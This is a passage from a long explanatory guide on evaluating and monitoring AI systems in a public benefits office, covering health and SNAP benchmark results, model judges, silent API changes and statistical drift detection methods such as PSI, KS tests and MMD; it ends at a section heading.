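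The rule for combining these points has a large effect on the score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, contrasts its own rule with that of HealthBench, an earlier benchmark from OpenAI. HealthBench lets success on one criterion make up for failure on another, whereas ClinConsensus requires an answer to cover the necessary points together. PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents working on patient records, is stricter still and passes a case only if every checkpoint in it passes. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that re-tests medical benchmarks, ran ten leading models on its 100 cases and 670 checkpoints. They failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, so they passed about 86%. If failures fell at random, the share of cases with no failure would be only

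0.864^6.7 ≈ 0.38

Failures probably cluster in the hard cases, which would raise that figure. Even so, a supplier could advertise the higher number and a critic could quote the lower one for the same work.

Errors also need weights. Suppose the office counts a wrongful refusal as 10 and a badly worded letter as 1. A version with 30 badly worded letters gets a penalty of 30. A version with five wrongful refusals and 15 badly worded letters has fewer errors but gets a penalty of 5 × 10 + 15 × 1 = 65. No statistical method can supply these weights, so the office should agree on them with the people it consulted at the start and publish the unweighted counts as well.

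Finally, the office records the baseline and sets the thresholds for an investigation before it sees new results. It might decide to investigate if accuracy on self-employed claims falls more than 5 points, roughly the margin of error, or if wrongful refusals rise at all. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* gives no universal pass mark and recommends that clinical and development teams set one for each use according to its risk.

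### Two health benchmarks and their scores

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional tests how well models help clinicians with consultations, paperwork and medical research. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues built it from conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT for Clinicians (*HealthBench Professional*, 2026). At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubrics. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on the benchmark, reports that the physicians came from 50 countries and 26 specialties. For comparison, responses written by specialists with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100.

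*InclusionMed* ran 22 models on the 525 tasks in the autumn of 2026, eight times each. Its ten highest-ranked models had these scores on four kinds of question:

| Kind of question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
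| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth across all the project's benchmarks but scored 21.0 on safety and ethics, so a hospital that relied only on the overall ranking would miss that score.

These scores do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Hicks and colleagues deliberately favored tasks that were hard for OpenAI's recent models. Difficult tasks are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as among the 15,079 candidates, and in about a third of the tasks, physicians were trying to make the model fail. For example, a model that scored 30 on hard tasks and 80 on the rest would average 75 if 10% of the tasks were hard, but 62.5 if 35% were. Selecting tasks that were hard for OpenAI's models may also put those models at a disadvantage. On the other hand, OpenAI sells the product on which the benchmark is based, and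 *MDIA* warns of the conflict of interest when a vendor also supplies the test.

CHI-Bench is closer to the work of a benefits office. It has 75 cases from US health administration, such as deciding whether an insurer should authorise a treatment. An AI agent follows a handbook, updates the records and makes a decision. It succeeds only if a program finds the records in order and the output meets a rubric. The best result in *InclusionMed* was 25.3%, reached by both Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Astra reached 16.0%. With so few cases, the margin of error could be nearly 10 points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. All of them failed most of the time.

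A benchmark can also become too easy. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) introduced PubHealthBench, more than 8,000 questions from UK public health guidance, and found that no model scored above 75% when answering in its own words. By November 2026, *InclusionMed* had excluded the version it tested because scores were saturated, with strong models too near the top for the test to separate them. A deployer has less reason to discard such a test, because if the office's system has scored 99% for a year, a fall to 93% is still a useful warning.

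### Two benchmarks for public benefits

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tests whether general-purpose models can guide people through SNAP, whose rules vary by state and sometimes by county. Its 459 questions cover every US state, Guam and the Virgin Islands. SNAP policy experts validated the rubrics, which contain 2,931 criteria. A second language model plays the client and answers the tested model's follow-up questions, and a third scores the conversation.

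One question is how long unspent benefits stay on the card of a Missouri resident who is no longer eligible. According to the notes for the question, Missouri removes benefits 274 days after issue, whether or not the person uses the card. The tested model searched the web but could not confirm which of two federal options the state had chosen. Its answer included that caveat and advised the client to plan for the stricter option, and it met three of the five criteria. Vals AI gives every criterion equal weight, though it hopes to classify questions by their stakes in the future.

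As of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. The experts found that models did worst on local office procedures, recent changes in the law, and questions that combine several rules. The benchmark has no pass mark based on what clients need. When the top score was 71.7%, Vals AI wrote that all models fell short because none had passed 75%. A later version of the analysis changed this threshold to 70%. Claude Opus 5 has since passed both thresholds, but this does not make it clearer whether an agency could rely on it.

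Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, built a SNAP benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions on California's rules. They took the topics from federal data on errors in SNAP cases, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and two professional SNAP auditors confirmed each answer. A chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers scored 85% on the questions used in the study.

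The team then tested how a chatbot's score affects the accuracy of staff who use it. It gave 45 questions each to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, some of whom saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right, while those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate got about 76%. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got only 65% right, because they did not always follow them. A wrong suggestion on an easy question cut accuracy by two-thirds. The participants could not look anything up, and over a third failed an attention check, so the figures may differ in a real office. Still, the results suggest that raising a chatbot's score from 90% to 100% may help clients less than the office expects.

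### Using cases from live traffic

Real conversations contain the vague, incomplete requests that test writers tend to leave out. HealthBench Professional uses conversations that physicians held with a working product, though many held them to test it. *ClinConsensus* draws on real clinical cases with identifying details removed. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) covers 823 encounters recorded through Hyperscribe, a clinical documentation tool, with rubrics that clinicians wrote for individual cases. Canvas Medical, which makes the tool, paid for the rubrics and employs several of the paper's authors.

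A deployer with a chatbot can test a new version by replaying its own logs. It samples past conversations, cuts each one off just before a reply, has the new version write that reply, and scores both versions. This works well for a single reply but less well for the rest of the conversation, because the user's next message responded to the old reply. Logs also omit people who gave up on the service or never tried it. The office also needs a lawful basis for using claimants' words this way, and a promise to delete names may not provide one.

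### Keeping the answers away from developers

If a developer trains a model on the test questions, the score no longer measures how well the model handles new cases. This can happen by accident because developers collect training text from the web. Vals AI therefore reserves 230 of its 459 questions for published results, and Majithia and colleagues keep one part of their data private. Gosciak and colleagues left 270 questions out of the data release for their benchmark, *SNAP scenarios*, but people worried about leakage into training data can request them separately.

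The answers to a private benchmark may still be public. One benchmark in *InclusionMed* is a private set of 312 diagnostic cases that the team adapted from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which a model could have read in training. Publishing results can also make a question less useful for testing later models. *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* describes how Guarino put one question about SNAP's asset limits to about 45 models to show how they had improved. A future model might answer it correctly because its training data included the published discussion.

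An office that tests a supplier's model exposes its questions to that supplier, and if it uses a model judge, it exposes the rubric as well. The contract should forbid the supplier from storing the material or training on it. Inside the office, the technician who edits the prompts should not have access to the locked questions.

### When to run the benchmark again

How often to test remains unsettled, as Rao and colleagues' workshops showed, but certain events clearly call for a rerun.

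| Event | Preparation | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduled date arrives | None | The current system, with the usual settings |
| The supplier offers a new model version | Keep the old version available | Both versions on the same claims |
| A technician edits the prompt or the guidance documents | Save the old text | Both configurations, on all types of claim |
| The law changes | Correct the affected answers | The old and the updated system on the corrected benchmark |

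A newer model can be worse at a particular job, so an agency that upgrades automatically could make its advice worse. On Vals AI's benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5%, while its successors GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56.6% and 59.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 6 points lower than Claude Opus 5.

The wording of a prompt also affects results. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) changed only the request and kept the clinical evidence and scoring the same. Models often left out investigations or parts of the follow-up plan when the request was broad, and they covered treatment and its side effects better when it was more detailed.

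Computing costs are rarely an obstacle to a monthly run. *InclusionMed* estimates a mean cost of $1.68 per task for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 6 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna. At those rates, running 500 claims would cost $840 with Opus or $32 with Luna, before any charge for a judge. Experts' time to update the answers is likely to cost more.

### Comparing two versions on the same claims

Suppose the benefits office runs a new model version on its 500 claims. It is newly wrong on 20 that the old version got right and newly right on 10 that the old version got wrong, so its raw score falls from 457 to 447. The other 470 claims do not help to tell the versions apart. If the two were equally good, each of the 30 changed claims would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, is

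p = 2 × (chance of 20 or more heads in 30 tosses) ≈ 0.10

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the office cannot conclude that the new version is worse, but it also cannot conclude that the new version is as good. The best estimate is a loss of 2 points on the benchmark, with a 95% range from a loss of about 4 points to almost no change. If the office had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of claims, the margin of error would have been 3.6 points instead of 2.1.

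More claims would help. If 1,000 claims gave 40 new errors and 20 corrections, p would be about 0.01. The office should also look at which errors changed, and it had decided in advance to count wrongful refusals separately. Suppose 12 of the 20 new errors are wrongful refusals, but only 2 of the 10 corrected ones were. The same test on those 14 claims gives p of about 0.01, and the office has good reason to refuse the upgrade. Choosing the category in advance matters because anyone who searches through enough categories afterwards will find an alarming one by chance.

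The effect on the public depends on which claims changed. A net 10 extra errors among the 200 standard claims lowers accuracy on that type by 5 percentage points. Because standard claims make up 70% of the caseload, that means 350 more wrong drafts a month. The same 10 errors among self-employed claims would mean 50 more.

Some claims will switch between right and wrong because outputs vary from run to run. The office can count these switches by running the old version twice. If 25 claims switch between those two runs, 30 switches between the old and new versions are not surprising. Averaging several runs per claim would give a steadier comparison.

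### Replacing items without losing the comparison

Benchmark answers go out of date. The office's did after the April rule change, and Majithia and colleagues expect theirs to as UK policy changes. But if the office replaces all its questions at once, it can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the system or from the new questions.

The usual solution is to replace part of the benchmark at a time. Suppose the office swaps 100 of its 500 claims for recent ones each quarter. The system scores 91% in June and 88% on the refreshed set in September. On the 400 claims common to both sets, it scores 91% each time, so the whole fall comes from the new claims, of which it got only 76 right. The office then runs its saved June version on the new claims. If that version also gets about 76 right, the system has not deteriorated. Either the newer claims are harder, or somebody had tuned the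 system to the old ones.

*InclusionMed* recommends the same approach for public benchmarks, which is to compare models on the tasks that two releases share, under the same conditions, and to record the version of the tasks, the scoring and the software. Vals AI's two published versions show how hard scores are to compare without this. Both use a test set of 230 questions, and twelve models appear in both sets of detailed results. In the June version, those models averaged 41.1% when they had to answer immediately without a web search, and 48.8% when they could ask the client questions. In version 1.1, the averages were 28.2% and 52.7%. Being able to ask questions therefore added about 8 points in the June version and 24 in version 1.1. Between the two versions, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6 points when it could both search the web and ask questions, and lost more than 16 when it could do neither,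 so no simple adjustment would convert one set of scores into the other. Vals AI does not explain the change.

### Checking a model judge against experts

A program can compare a decision with the settled answer, but scoring a letter requires reading it. A model judge can do this, marking each criterion in the rubric as passed or failed. Its mistakes affect the score, so the office needs to know how often it wrongly passes a criterion and how often it wrongly fails one.

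Vals AI compared four candidate judges with SNAP experts on 20 responses containing 124 criteria. It chose Claude Opus 4.7, whose results were:

| | Experts passed the criterion | Experts failed the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 67 | 7 |
| Judge failed it | 15 | 33 |

Vals AI reports agreement of 80.6%, or 100 of the 124 criteria, although the four published counts add up to only 122. Those counts give a kappa of about 0.61. The judge was stricter than the experts, passing 74 criteria where they passed 82, so scores on the benchmark may be somewhat too low. But it also passed 7 of the 40 criteria that the experts failed. At that rate it would miss about one in six faults, which matters if a fault means a missing warning about an appeal deadline.

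The sample was small, so the margin of error on the 80.6% is about 7 points, and probably more because the criteria came from only 20 responses. The other candidates agreed with the experts on 98 or 99 criteria, so the choice between them was close to arbitrary. All 20 responses came from GPT 5.5, so the exercise could not show whether a Claude judge favours Claude models, two of which now lead the table. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* lists judges' preference for their own outputs and for long ones among the known biases, and recommends using a judge from a different model family. Vals AI's ranking may still be right, but to check it, experts would have to score responses from several companies' models without knowing which model wrote them.

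Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how much agreement to expect from a judge. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, the judge agreed with clinicians on 80.1% of decisions, and clinicians agreed with one another on 84.0%. A judge at 80% may therefore be nearly as consistent as a second clinician. Its errors can still be more harmful, because a judge may make the same mistake on every letter, while different people's errors partly cancel out.

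For its letters, the benefits office has two caseworkers mark a few hundred criteria without seeing the judge's marks, and it counts false passes and false fails for each type of claim. It then keeps the judge's model version and instructions fixed. If either changes, the office repeats the check and has the new judge re-mark the old letters, or a change in the judge will look like a change in the system. (A later section explains how to combine a judge's scores with a smaller number of checked cases.)

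### Silent changes in models reached over an interface

An office that uses a supplier's model through an API cannot see what the supplier is running. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to this problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

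The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these were changes in behaviour and did not show a loss of ability. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on those had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither could do the task. Many of the June programs failed only because the model had put formatting marks around the code. The criticism is fair with regard to ability, and it is a good reason to include both kinds of answer in a test. A change in behaviour can still stop a deployer's system from working. If the office's software expects each draft to begin with "approve" or "refuse" and the model starts adding a greeting, the software will misroute claims even if the model's reasoning is good.

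Newer methods test for the change directly. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected outputs to the same prompts from a supplier's interface and from a reference copy of the model, then tested statistically whether the two sets could have come from the same source. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues request a single word or word fragment and record the probabilities the model assigns to the candidates. This is cheap enough to do often and can reveal very small changes, but it works only if the supplier discloses the probabilities.

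The office has no reference copy of a closed model, but it can compare new results with its own earlier ones. Suppose the system approved a borderline claim in 90 of 100 runs at release and approves the same claim in 70 of 100 this week. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so something has changed, perhaps the model or the office's own software. The probe does not show whether the drafts have become better or worse, but it gives the office a reason to run the full benchmark ahead of schedule.

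### Optimising for the score

People who are judged by a fixed score will try to raise it, and the easiest way may not improve the work. For example, longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, so HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. Scores can also mislead buyers. Some of the Amsterdam staff interviewed by Samson and colleagues admitted that raw scores would incline them to pick the top model, even if another did as well in practice and better suited the city's other values. The city's public overview therefore shows factuality and honesty as ratings from 1 to 5.

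The objection is weaker when the questions are a fair sample of the office's work. If a technician rewrites the guidance on irregular earnings because the system did poorly on those questions, the new guidance should help with live claims too. The problem is fixes that help only on the test, such as an instruction that happens to settle one taxi driver's claim.

Splitting the benchmark can expose such fixes. The office lets its technicians study 250 of the claims and locks away the other 250, with the same mix of types in each half. After a month of changes, the score on the open half has risen from 91% to 97%, while the score on the locked half is still 91%. Nearly all of the apparent improvement was specific to claims the technicians had seen. The locked half also becomes less reliable with use, because each decision to keep or discard a change based on that half's score reveals a little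 about the claims in it. The office should therefore use it rarely and replace its claims over time.

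## Detecting that the inputs have changed

New kinds of claim appear only among live cases, and an office can look for them before anyone has worked out the right answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that changes in inputs and outputs stand in for performance because the right answers are often unavailable in live use.

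### Two windows, a distance and an alarm

The usual procedure compares two batches of cases. The *reference window* holds cases from a period when the system performed acceptably, such as January's 10,000 claims, and the *current window* holds recent ones. The office calculates a distance between the two and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a preset threshold.

If the office compares each month only with the month before, it can miss a slow change because every step is small. Comparing each month with a fixed reference period avoids this but also picks up ordinary seasonal variation, so an office with busy and quiet seasons may prefer to compare June with the previous June.

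The length of the period being compared also affects whether a shift is detected. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, monitored a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years. With a rolling 14-day window, they detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. But a short window holds fewer cases, which makes small changes harder to detect.

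### The population stability index

Banks have long had this problem. A credit scorecard predicts whether a borrower will default, and the bank may wait a year to find out. In the meantime it checks whether its customers still resemble those on whom it built the scorecard. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index (PSI) as something of an industry standard for this check:

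PSI = sum over categories of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share ÷ reference share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a category grows, both factors are positive, and if it shrinks, both are negative, so every change adds to the total. Suppose the closure of a large employer moves the benefits office's mix of claims from 70/20/10 to 50/25/25:

| Type of claim | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln of the ratio | Contribution |
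|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |
| Variable income | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 | +0.223 | 0.011 |
| Self-employed | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 | +0.916 | 0.137 |
| PSI | | | | | about 0.22 |

The system still handles each type as well as before, but its overall accuracy falls:

0.50 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.93

Wrong drafts rise from 500 to 700 a month, and 375 of the 700 concern self-employed people. If the same change had happened in ten equal monthly steps, the index comparing each month with the previous one would have stayed below 0.003.

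By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The office would therefore record a "small" change in a period when its errors rose by 40%, because the index measures only how far the shares have moved and does not account for which claims the system is more likely to get wrong.

Critics cited by du Pisanie and colleagues have pointed out that the rule also ignores the number of cases and categories. An office with 100 claims a month, spread evenly over ten categories, would exceed 0.1 by chance alone in more than a third of months. With 10,000 claims a month, it would almost never reach even 0.01 by chance. The index becomes infinite if a category appears in only one of the two windows, so analysts have to merge rare categories or leave them out.

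du Pisanie and colleagues propose two alternatives. One adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category, which gives the proportion of the two distributions that overlaps. For the office this is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80, a figure that a manager can understand without any statistics. The other is a weighted average of effect sizes, and they suggest treating values above 0.1 as important in practice. The office's shift scores 0.38, well past that line, although the PSI rule calls it small.

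### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Income, age and other quantities have no natural categories. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares such a quantity across the two windows. For every amount z, the analyst works out the share of cases at or below z in each window, written F(z), and takes the widest gap:

D = largest value, over all z, of |F_reference(z) − F_current(z)|

Suppose 60% of January's claims report monthly earnings of £1,000 or less, compared with 45% of June's, and the gap is no wider at any other amount. Then D is 0.15. With 500 claims in each window, chance would produce a gap above about 0.09 only one time in twenty, so the office raises an alarm.

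With 10,000 claims in each window, that limit falls to about 0.02, and trivial changes start to set off alarms. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with samples of 100,000 customers, in which the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, which is the chance of a gap this large if nothing had changed, yet few bankers would care about half a percentage point. An office with many cases therefore also needs to decide how large a change must be to matter.

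The KS test requires values that have an order. For unordered categories, such as whether somebody applied online, by phone or in person, the chi-squared test compares the counts instead. An office that tests 40 fields at the 5% level should also expect about two false alarms each time, even if nothing has changed. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. (Repeating the tests every month adds further false alarms, which the next section deals with.)

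### Maximum mean discrepancy

Field-by-field tests can miss a change in how fields combine. The share of claimants under 25 and the share who are self-employed might both stay constant while self-employment moves from older claimants to younger ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It asks whether two cases from the same window tend to be more alike than two cases from different windows:

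MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

The function k(a, b) measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ σ), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the cases and σ sets the scale. It equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones. Suppose average similarity is 0.62 for pairs of old claims, 0.58 for pairs of new claims and 0.55 for pairs with one of each. Then MMD² = 0.62 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10.

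To judge whether 0.10 is large, the analyst pools all the claims, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the value. If only 3 of 1,000 such splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is about 0.003. The method compares every claim with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sample size.

### A classifier that tells old cases from new

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict which window a claim came from. The analyst takes equal numbers of old and new claims, trains the classifier on half of them, and tests it on the other half. If the windows are alike, the classifier will do no better than chance, which is about 50% accuracy.

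To detect the office's shift, a classifier given only the claim type could label every standard claim "old" and the rest "new". It would be right on about 600 of 1,000 held-out claims (60%). Random guessing would almost never get that many right.

The classifier also identifies cases that staff can read to find out what has changed, which they can't learn from an index of 0.22 alone. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) ranks cases by how confidently the classifier assigns them to the new window. In the benefits office, a caseworker who looked at the top 20 would soon see that they came from self-employed people.

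### Turning text and images into numbers

The KS test and MMD work on numbers, but most of a claim file is text. Analysts usually start with an *embedding*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a model computes from a text or image. Similar items tend to get similar lists. MMD can compare whole lists, while the KS test can compare the numbers at one position at a time. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) reduced each chest X-ray to 512 numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it.

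An organisation can also detect changed inputs from the monitored model's own outputs. The X-ray model gave 14 scores, one for each finding it could report, and a change in the pattern of those scores is a sign that the X-rays have changed. This method, called black box shift detection, suits organisations that can see a system's scores but not its workings.

Any such summary discards information, and a change in the discarded part goes unseen. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct inputs that change while their representation stays the same, though they expect this to be rare unless someone does it deliberately. It may be less rare in benefit claims, where an embedding can place two letters close together if they differ only in the word "not" or in two swapped digits of a wage, either of which could decide the award. Averages of outputs lose even more information.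 du Pisanie and colleagues describe two customer attributes that drift in opposite directions, so the average predicted risk barely moves and an analyst who watches only the average concludes that nothing has happened.

The choice of representation can also cause false alarms. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) compared the KS test and MMD on documents with known amounts of drift. In one set-up, which represented each document by weighted word counts compressed to fewer dimensions, MMD reported drift even when there was none. The KS test did better, but its p-values still averaged only 0.05 with no drift, where a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5. An office should first run its detector on two random halves of the same month's claims, and distrust it if it often reports drift.

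New tests for text are still appearing. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the two samples and counts the reference items whose nearest neighbour is also a reference item. A high count means the two samples differ. The test was competitive with MMD-style tests at detecting invented content and machine-written text from a language model's internal representations of prompts and responses. These results don't show whether it works as well on a stream of letters from the public.

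### Experiments that compare detectors

Rabanser and colleagues ran the comparison on which much later work builds. They took handwritten digits and small photographs and altered them in ways they controlled, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. Then they counted how often each method raised an alarm at the 5% level:

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
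|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on a model's output scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Simple KS tests on a classifier's output scores did best overall, and any organisation with a classifier already has those scores. The size of the shift mattered as much as the method. With 100 images, the best KS approach detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones.

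A change in a hospital's patients is very different from artificial noise on photographs. Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays taken in an Ontario hospital system between 2016 and 2020, a period that included the arrival of COVID-19. A detector that combined the autoencoder's numbers with the model's outputs raised an alarm during the first wave, after some delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who has a finding above one who does not.

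The 14 findings did not include COVID-19, so this result does not show that the drift was harmless. A model can still recognise the old conditions when it has no label for the new one. Software also extracted the ground truth from the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect automatic labels too.

They then artificially changed the mix of patients and found that sensitivity varied in ways they could not explain. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients aged 65 or over the increase had to be 30%. Sample size also made a large difference. When they added male patients, a sample of 500 images never gave a p-value below 0.1, and a sample of 4,000 gave one below 0.05 only at a 40% increase. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

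Subasri and colleagues tested several combinations on artificial shifts and chose MMD on model outputs for their hospital records. When two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive version, the detector found no shift. At another hospital, changes in how often staff ordered two other blood tests produced shifts, and the model got worse for several groups of patients, with AUROC falling by 0.12 for respiratory disease. Checking only a list of known equipment changes would have flagged the troponin test and missed the change in ordering.

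*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, inserted drift at known points in seven real datasets and tested 14 detectors on them. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a set time of the change. Three detectors, SEED, STEPD and ABCD, were consistently the best. The comparison is less relevant to an office that doesn't know the right answers, because most detectors in this field need those answers to track a model's error rate, though ABCD monitors the inputs. The experiment also shuffled each dataset to remove patterns over time, such as seasons, so it could not measure how many false alarms those patterns would cause.

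### Harmless and harmful drift

Every detector described so far can flag a harmless change. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. The detectors correctly detected a shift, but the model was as accurate as before. The detectors also found a highly significant difference between the standard training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as random samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which made no difference to the model.

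In other cases, a model does perform worse when a test detects a change in its inputs. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of a feeding tube on X-rays. Its developers used a KS test to look for sudden changes in the make of X-ray machine, the patients' ages or the hospital department. The p-value was 0.41 when the manufacturer stayed the same and below 0.001 when it changed, and the model did worse on every set in which one of these factors had changed.

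Evidence from language models is mixed on whether larger shifts do more harm, and so on whether the distance can serve as a rough measure of danger. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small language models on requests from one period, group of users or place and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o compared these models' answers with those of "oracle" models trained on requests like those in the test, and judged which were better.

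They measured the shift with MAUVE, a score based on embeddings, in which 1 means that two collections of text are alike:

| What differed | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Requests from different user groups were slightly more alike than requests from different periods, but the models lost about twice as often across groups as across periods. Among the comparisons over time, a longer gap brought both a larger shift and more losses. A shift score may therefore be useful for tracking one kind of change but misleading for comparing different kinds.

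Some of the contrast probably arises because the oracle in the comparisons over time was trained on all the months up to the test, including the other model's training months, whereas the user groups were separate. The percentages come from head-to-head comparisons between small models, so an 87% loss rate does not mean that 87% of the answers were bad. The choice of measure also mattered, since perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts a text, showed much less difference from random samples than MAUVE did.

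Several research groups have tried to build detectors that react only to harmful shifts. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, start from the observation that models fitted to the same data tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on cases where they are likely to fail. Their method, D3M, creates many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and records how often the most divergent version disagrees with the model in use. An alarm follows if the rate is unusually high compared with familiar cases. They tested it on shifts known to reduce accuracy, with only 50 new cases at a time:

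| Detector | Heart patients at other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned similarity function | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron (an earlier disagreement method) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The new photographs differed only subtly from the old ones, and the ordinary detectors almost always missed the shift even though it made the model worse. On hospital records, a model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older patients, accuracy clearly fell and all the methods raised alarms.

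D3M's results varied widely between runs on the heart data, and its guarantees hold only under assumptions about the kind of shift. It also needs access to the model's internal layers, which a benefits office that rents a language model does not have. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou and colleagues instead train a second model to estimate the first one's errors and monitor those estimates. An office could do this without access to the internal layers, but it would need many checked cases to train the second model, and the estimates may be least accurate on the unfamiliar cases that matter.

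### Concept drift behind unchanged inputs

Suppose the April change to the allowance rules makes the system wrong on 200 self-employed claims a month that it used to get right. Neither the forms nor the drafts change. Every number that one could compute from them is distributed just as it was in March, and so no detector, however sophisticated, can do better than chance without some information about the new right answers. This table sets the rule change beside two changes in the claim mix:

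| Change | Claim mix | PSI | Accuracy | Wrong drafts a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70/20/10 | 0 | 95% | 500 |
| More self-employed claims | 50/25/25 | 0.22 | 93% | 700 |
| More standard claims | 88/8/4 | 0.21 | 96.2% | 380 |
| New allowance rule | 70/20/10 | 0 | 93% | 700 |

Accuracy falls in one case and rises in another when the index is about 0.2, and a fall as large as any other occurs when the index is zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example from debt collection. Rising prices can make borrowers less able to repay while every attribute in the scorecard stays the same, and the index is then falsely reassuring.

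Concept drift often comes with some shift in the inputs, because whatever changes the right answers may also change who applies. But the office cannot count on this. For changes in the law, it can get better warning by reading the new regulations before they take effect.

### What an alarm justifies

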